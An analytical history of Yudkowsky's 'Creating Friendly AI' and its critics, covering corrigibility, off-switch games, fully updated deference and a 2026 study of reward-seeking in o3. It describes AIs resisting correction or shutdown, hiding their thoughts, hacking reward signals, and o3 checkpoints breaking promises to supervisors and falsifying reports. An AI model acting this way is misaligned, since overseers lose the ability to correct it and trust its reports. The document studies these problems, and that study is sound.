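- The AI's values must converge at least as far as human intuitions do. He guesses that at least 95 per cent of people would agree that exterminating humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis is unfriendly.
- The AI must be at least as trustworthy as any living human, or any human who had uploaded their mind and improved it to superintelligence. Any extra safety from waiting for a better AI must be small compared with the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime, such as a war fought with nanotechnology.
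- Whatever any one person could gain or lose from the remaining disagreement must be tiny compared with what everyone gains.

The Riemann example is easy. An AI could get it right and still have no answer to disputes between people who want different things.

### Safeguards that the AI agrees to

A self-modifying AI could remove any safeguard it objected to, so Yudkowsky wants it to agree with its safeguards. He thinks it would, as long as it had no instinct to favour itself. It would recommend safeguards for any other new and untested AI, and should reach the same conclusion when it looks at its own code. He calls this agreement unity of will.

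Yudkowsky's main example is the rule that the AI must never try to hide its actions or thoughts from its programmers. This is an ethical injunction, a rule without exceptions, because the AI is more likely to break it when it shouldn't than when it should. He accepts that hiding would sometimes be right, for instance if the programmers were about to damage the AI by mistake. But an AI that had gone wrong might feel just as justified in hiding things, and he considers that case more probable and more disastrous. If a young AI knows only that its future self wants to hide something, it should conclude that its future self has probably gone wrong.

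An AI that has already gone wrong probably won't care about the rule. The rule is useful earlier, while the AI is still Friendly and can help build defences against what it might become. One such defence is a "poor man's flight recorder", which writes the AI's thoughts in readable form to storage that it can't alter. Any intention to hide something would then be recorded before the AI could act on it, but a human would still have to recognise it.

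Wisdom tournaments are meant to prepare the AI for mistakes that nobody foresaw. The AI solves a problem, then solves it again with some of its knowledge suppressed, or with false information and faulty reasoning added. Yudkowsky would even give it "an instinct to kill and destroy" to see whether it stayed Friendly. Running a copy altered this way would create the danger he wants to prepare for, so he suggests that the AI only imagine its altered self while watching all of that self's thoughts. He is "not quite sure" how to make this safe.

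### The conversation with Aileen

In June 2002, Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue with an imaginary AI called Aileen to show what the design should achieve. The programmer explains that if programmers are horrified by what their AI is about to do, they have probably built its goal system wrongly. There are exceptions, such as selfish programmers who are horrified that their AI has become altruistic, so Aileen should ask whether the programmers would still object if they were more intelligent.

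Aileen objects that the AIs in "Love thy mommy and daddy" went wrong because of how they reasoned, and that an AI in their position would trust its own reasoning over a rule of thumb about horrified programmers. The programmer suggests treating every statement as possibly wrong, but this barely helps, because general doubt gives no particular reason to side with the programmers. The difference in consequences persuades Aileen. If it gives way and the programmers are wrong, it can probably put things right later, but if it refuses and they are right, the damage is permanent.

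Aileen then concludes that if the programmers contradict what they said earlier about how to recognise mistakes in order to get its agreement, they are probably wrong, and giving way could do the permanent damage. The programmer agrees. So even this cooperative AI has grounds for refusing a correction, and it might refuse programmers who had sincerely found a better way to recognise mistakes.

Yudkowsky felt "tentatively ready" to call the design "structurally inescapable", because the AI should be able to recognize any flaw he could imagine. But he wrote both sides of the conversation with the AI, so it shows how he wanted an AI to respond and doesn't explain how to build one that would.

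### When the AI has nothing left to ask

The AI's motive for accepting correction lasts only as long as the programmers know something it doesn't. In Yudkowsky's example, asking the programmers raises its chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 90 per cent. Suppose it later becomes 95 per cent sure of X on its own, and programmers who are right 90 per cent of the time say Y. Its confidence in X falls only to about 68 per cent, so it still chooses X and had no reason to ask.

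Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied the same motive in their off-switch game, in which a robot can either act at once or wait for a human who may switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the human always judges correctly, only a good plan goes ahead, so waiting is worth 6. If the human is right a fraction *r* of the time, waiting is worth 10*r* − 4, which is more than 2 only when *r* is above 0.6. A robot that was 95 per cent sure of its plan would wait only for a human who was right more than 95 per cent of the time.

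*The Veto Variable* (2026) says that for the robot to defer, it must be uncertain by the right amount and the human's decisions must be rational enough to be informative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves note that if the robot can get the same information elsewhere, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who signals their preferences to a robot, which then decides whether to defer. It proves that the robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. Otherwise, the robot must be uncertain for the switch to be safe, and even that may not be enough.

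The general objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, raised it against Russell's research group, according to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work, gives the argument. Suppose an AI thinks its true goal is equally likely to be either of two, and that humans know which. If it pursued a compromise between them, it would score, say, 40, while the humans would score 70 on the right goal if it let them take over. If those were the only options, the AI would let them shut it down. But it could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knew the right goal, and then pursue that goal better than they could, for a score of 100. It would prefer this plan even before it had learned anything, as long as it expected to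 learn the right goal.

If designers made the right goal impossible to learn from human behaviour, that behaviour would be a poor guide to the goal, and the AI would have no reason to let humans take over, as Arbital explains.

*Creating Friendly AI* treats deference to the programmers as temporary. Yudkowsky expected a mature AI to outgrow its programmers, and an AI that had learned what Friendliness is would not need them. The danger is an AI that is wrong about what it is trying to learn. One example, from Astral Codex Ten, is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure which colour that is, but nothing it learns about colours will make it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

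Causal validity semantics is supposed to cover this case by letting the AI doubt its own method of learning from the programmers. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a similar aim. The AI would let programmers correct it because its formula for learning from them may be wrong, instead of extracting what they know and then ignoring them. But an AI that can represent a possible error can also try to resolve it by learning more, using the same faulty reasoning. Arbital reports that, as of 2017, no formal proposal for getting from uncertainty to the right values had survived criticism.

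Thornley instead proposes building an AI with no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time, an approach *The Veto Variable* also describes. Its willingness to be switched off would then not depend on doubt about its goals. That would help with shutdown, but the AI could still resist changes to its goals.

### Following the corrections instead of their meaning

Yudkowsky himself names another danger. If the AI adjusts its goals according to what the programmers type, its supposed goals may be "mere proxies" for the typing. The AI would then care about getting certain corrections, not about what they were meant to teach. As long as the corrections were accurate, nobody could tell the difference from its behaviour.

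*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for this difference in language models. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's output and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code, while users or company leaders wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy followed the grader's preference, the model was putting the grader first.

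The researchers used documents because a model might not believe a preference stated in its instructions, or might recognise it as a test. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, not how AIs behaved, so the models had no example to copy.

Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, while their preferences between users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed little. The rise was clear on some sets of coding tasks and uncertain on others. The researchers then made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking its promise. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the share of attempts in which it did so:

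| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. In a second test, the model could falsify a report to regulators. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

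To check their method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, one each to please the grader, users and company leaders, and tested whether the method could identify whom each model was trained to please. It mostly could, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, not to the method, though they can't rule out that something in the documents favoured one side.

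The o3 experiment suggests that a model can go through a lot of correction and learn to follow the corrector instead of what the corrector was trying to teach. Højmark and colleagues warn that if such a model misbehaves, training against the behaviour may only change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The experiment doesn't refute Yudkowsky's design, because o3 wasn't built to that design.

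## The companion guidelines, the critics and Yudkowsky's retreat

The Singularity Institute published the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* because it wanted other AI projects to adopt parts of this design. The Guidelines recommend design features that developers might need in the near future. Yudkowsky describes *Creating Friendly AI*, in its preface, as background to the shorter Guidelines.

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted some of the guidelines' recommendations, of which there were at least seven, in his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003). The ones he quoted are about how an AI should learn its own supergoal. One deals with changes to the supergoal's content. Another asks for causal validity semantics and requires the AI to model "the causal process that led to the AI's creation". *Creating Friendly AI* also included a feature for the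 takeoff itself, called controlled ascent, in which an AI that noticed it was improving very fast would hold back until its programmers had caught up on teaching it Friendliness.

The Guidelines were only advice, and Yudkowsky disapproved of compulsion. In CFAI's policy chapter he gave a minus to regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology altogether), and a plus to selective support for projects that take Friendliness seriously. Alex_Altair's wiki summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, lists some of his reasons. AI is the only one of the most powerful technologies that its makers can give a conscience, so a Friendly AI would help people handle later dangers. Faster computers also make it easier to build an AI without understanding it, but no easier to make it Friendly, so a delay would favour the careless. Yudkowsky expected that making an AI Friendly would take little effort compared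 with building it.

Yudkowsky expected any rules Congress made for AI to be "completely unworkable". He also thought them unnecessary, because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were most likely to handle Friendliness well. This fits badly with his point that faster computers let people build an AI they don't understand, since the leading project may then simply be the one with the most computers.

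### Hibbard's critique and the reply

Hibbard posted his critique to two mailing lists on 9 May 2003, and Yudkowsky replied shortly after midnight. Hibbard's longest objection was that Yudkowsky had neglected politics. Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on wealthy organisations' $5 billion computers rather than researchers' $5,000 desktops. Corporations would build AIs to pursue profit, and governments would build them to pursue political and military power, whatever their researchers wanted. A government might also seize the research, as had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, with an agency to monitor developers and enforce the rules.

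"There is nothing to fight over," Yudkowsky answered. He was worried about accidents rather than greed, and argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it values that represented humanity fairly. Without that knowledge, people would get something they had not asked for, so those who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also listed and rejected six assumptions behind Hibbard's politics, including that AIs are tools which amplify their users' goals, that there will be no hard takeoff, and that government workers could tell from an AI's design whether it was safe.

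If Yudkowsky is right, anyone able to build a selfish AI could have built a fair one, but they wouldn't necessarily choose to. He relied on their character for that, because he found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". Hibbard had already warned, citing history, that trusting individuals' good intentions is dangerous, and he turned out to be right about who would own the big computers.

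Yudkowsky conceded much more about the recommendations themselves. Hibbard complained that neither the Guidelines nor CFAI set rigorous standards for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organisation could define them to suit itself. "Yes, I know," Yudkowsky replied. "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He said a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He didn't have such a theory yet and agreed that this was alarming.

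Yudkowsky went further, saying that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject well enough to have written them from scratch. A researcher with that understanding would not need guidelines. Less than two years after the institute published its own guidelines, he had in effect conceded that they could not protect the researchers who most needed them.

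Hibbard also asked what would guide the AI while it was still developing. In CFAI's fullest account of Friendliness, the AI distinguishes between what all humans share, what varies between them by degree, and what belongs to a single personality. It then works towards a form of altruism based on the first two. Hibbard thought that only a superintelligence could do this, and that Yudkowsky had left the AI's values before that point to its programmers. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI shouldn't be meddling in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He agreed that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI.

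Hibbard and Yudkowsky did not resolve their disagreement about the nature of intelligence. Hibbard argued that Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in, cannot produce intelligence without sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky compared non-Bayesian reasoning to a perpetual motion machine and said that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. But Hibbard had called Bayesian reasoning insufficient, not unnecessary, and even if all good reasoning is Bayesian, that doesn't explain how to build a machine that learns.

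### Goertzel's objection to the top goal

Ben Goertzel wrote an endorsement for the front of CFAI, calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But in a May 2002 essay on AI morality, Goertzel (2002) judged CFAI's design very unlikely to work.

Goertzel accepted arranging values in a hierarchy but thought Yudkowsky had built his upside down. In Goertzel's theory of mind, which he calls the dual network, more abstract ideas sit higher and control the more concrete ones below. "Be good to humans" is a fairly concrete value, yet Yudkowsky puts it above general ones such as creating new ideas. Goertzel expected an AI that kept rewriting itself to drift towards the more natural order, and its values to go through "a total upheaval" on the way. He considered the risk of such failures "extremely high", though he admitted that nobody could calculate it, and believed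 that Yudkowsky considered it fairly low.

Goertzel's own system, Novamente, had a component called a PleasureNode, roughly equivalent to the brain's pleasure signals. He wired it to respond when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them, or preserved old ones that had been valuable. He couldn't wire in a concern for life or human happiness, because a young AI has no idea what these are. Instead, its teachers would raise its pleasure directly when it was around happy people. He thought values taught this way had "at least a prayer of survival".

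If Goertzel is right about which values last, the AI will keep valuing new patterns but may well stop valuing people. He also needs to explain why an AI would let its values drift at all, since an AI that judges each change to its code by its present goals has a reason to reject any change that would replace those goals.

Goertzel had some practical evidence on a smaller matter: in experiments with early prototypes, his team had to make staying healthy a goal in its own right. A young AI needs to know immediately that using up all its memory is bad, and can't be left to work out that this would eventually hurt somebody else. In a cleanly Friendly system, however, self-maintenance is always a subgoal. Yudkowsky could answer that the programmers need only tell the AI that running out of memory would make it less useful, just as they tell it about curiosity. Neither man had an AI advanced enough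 to settle the question.

### A new account of what Friendliness is

Under CFAI's starting content, an AI would try to fulfil people's requests. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A fulfils his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

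Volition is harder to work out when Fred wants to murder Steve. Fred says he is protecting other people, but he hates Steve, and he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he had less hatred. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes in this way and act where they agreed. A weak, confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent, because the AI would not simply count votes.

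The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this was no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably was a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Two days later he demoted these rules on agreement, because he had confused a pleasant society to live in with a starting point for the AI. The starting point only had to work well enough for the AI to find out what humanity would want in its place.

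Yudkowsky presented all this as an update to the part of the theory that describes what Friendliness is. He judged that his first attempt had been "not even close" to correct, though he could see the beginnings of the new model in it. He still believed that programmers have no special moral authority, and that the AI needs a way out if they choose wrongly.

Yudkowsky had changed his mind about how hard the rest would be. He now said it would be easier to wipe out humanity than to build a Friendly AI, and that the hard part was finding a kind of goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". For instance, an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

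Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called the new theory an improvement because it no longer depended on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". He objected to Yudkowsky's smiley-face example, which he thought assumed a superintelligence worse than ordinary people at telling humans from drawings. The example doesn't require that, because the AI could know that a drawing is not a person and still have a goal that drawings satisfy.

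Hibbard's political objection is harder to answer. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail "visibly and safely". Hibbard pointed out that such a failure wouldn't stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by other means.

### The demand for proof

In CFAI, Yudkowsky had proposed a "Law of Pragmatism", according to which any form of cognition that can be formalised mathematically is too simple to contribute materially to intelligence. The law was already hard to reconcile with his reply to Hibbard, in which he treated a mathematical theory of probability as the basis of all reasoning.

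By January 2005 Yudkowsky wanted mathematical assurance. In *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), a message to the SL4 mailing list, he asked for a model of the AI that puts essentially all of the probability on Friendly outcomes. He defined Friendliness, in the technical sense, as an invariant, a property that one can prove a self-improving AI will keep. As an example of the right attitude, he cited Eric Drexler's work on nanotechnology, in which Drexler designs a component out of unreliable atoms and calculates its chance of failure as 10⁻⁶⁴.

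A proof could still be useless. Suppose somebody proves that an AI will always maximise its "reward channel", meaning a big green button that its makers press. The AI might make "reward channel" refer to a counter inside itself and run the counter up. The theorem would still be true. Yudkowsky therefore divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants that a self-improving AI could provably keep.
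2. Given one of these invariants, design an AI that proves it will keep it.
3. Find a formal way to turn a human intention into an invariant, and to check the result.
4. Intend something good.

Turning intentions into invariants is the old problem of causal validity in mathematical form. Yudkowsky still wanted the AI to examine the whole process that created it, including its programmers' fallible thinking, and to report anything a human would call a mistake. He now also wanted the formal theory to include this check, even if it gave only 90 per cent confidence, but he was "still trying to figure out" how to do it.

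Yudkowsky did not mention the Law of Pragmatism in the message. The two positions are barely compatible, because a mind too complicated to formalise might still have one simple, provable property. But the law gave readers of CFAI little reason to look for such a proof, and four years later he was including it in the definition of Friendliness.

Hibbard objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem was an obstacle to proving an AI stable, since any consistent formal system of the relevant kind leaves some true statements unproved. But the theorem does not show that the AI's stability would be one of those statements. Yudkowsky had also allowed for a proof that the AI is stable *if* ordinary arithmetic is consistent, which does not require proving arithmetic's consistency from within.

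### What Yudkowsky took back

In a series of autobiographical posts in autumn 2008, Yudkowsky described how his thinking had changed. In one of them, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced the change to the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Human intelligence and natural selection both do this, and so did a mindless physical effect he had invented for a science fiction story. Once he stopped picturing an agent that wants things, he could see that a superintelligence might steer the future anywhere, even towards nothing but paperclips. In 2001 he had not been sure that this was possible.

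In that post he condemns his 1997 goal system and does not name CFAI. He had finally understood that the older system would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. But one of his remarks applies directly to CFAI. He writes that people who think of intelligence as achieving goals can easily talk about "an AI realizing that its goals aren't what the programmers really meant", but that this talk doesn't translate if they picture a process that squeezes the future. CFAI was supposed to produce an AI that realises this about its goals. He was still pursuing the idea in 2005, so he seems to have kept the aim but given up the belief that he had described a mechanism.

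He also dropped the 2001 plan for the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he says that in late 2002 he realised he had to stop and admit, "I don't know how to do this yet." As recently as June 2002, in the dialogue with Aileen, he had come close to calling CFAI's design inescapable.

CFAI's test for when to launch an AI had compared the danger of going ahead with the danger of waiting. Yudkowsky now rejected that kind of comparison, because a project can be the best one available and still be unsafe. He decided that the only thing that could have saved him was refusing to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". CFAI's case against regulation had also rested partly on the good sense of leading researchers. That autumn he still doubted that governments would do anything sensible about Friendly AI, but he now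 thought many of his old hopes for science and private industry were just as mistaken.

Yudkowsky still believed in a takeoff but was less strict about its timing. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he says his core argument would hold even if the takeoff took two years rather than a week. He expected that, by default, researchers with "shallow insights" would build an AI whose values might drift as it improved itself and then freeze for good once it was clever enough to protect them.

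It is harder to establish that Yudkowsky disowned CFAI as a whole. Tiiba, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes him as calling most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete" on his homepage and attributing anything from 2001 or earlier to a different person with the same name. In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a thread on the same site, one participant mentions his "insistence that it is obsolete", but adds that some people at the institute found important points in CFAI that he had not made elsewhere. Neither commenter identifies the claims he rejected.

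### Whether anyone can build it now

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. Developers create modern AI through training, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe nobody knows how to make that training produce the goals developers want.

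Yudkowsky does not regard the task as impossible in principle. In a 2023 essay for *Time* magazine, he wrote that surviving the creation of something much smarter than humans would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights. He said humanity had none of these ready, and called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

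A halt is close to the relinquishment that Yudkowsky had marked with a minus in 2001, and it depends on the governments he had expected to write unworkable rules. Hibbard wanted officials to make sure that AIs had values which served the public, and Yudkowsky had told him there was "Not a chance" of forcing Friendly AI on a developer who opposed it. To enforce a halt, officials would have to find large collections of computer chips and limit their use, but they would not have to judge an AI's values, as Hibbard's proposal required. The case for limiting chips draws on a premise that Yudkowsky already held in 2001, that more computing power makes it easier to build an AI without understanding it.
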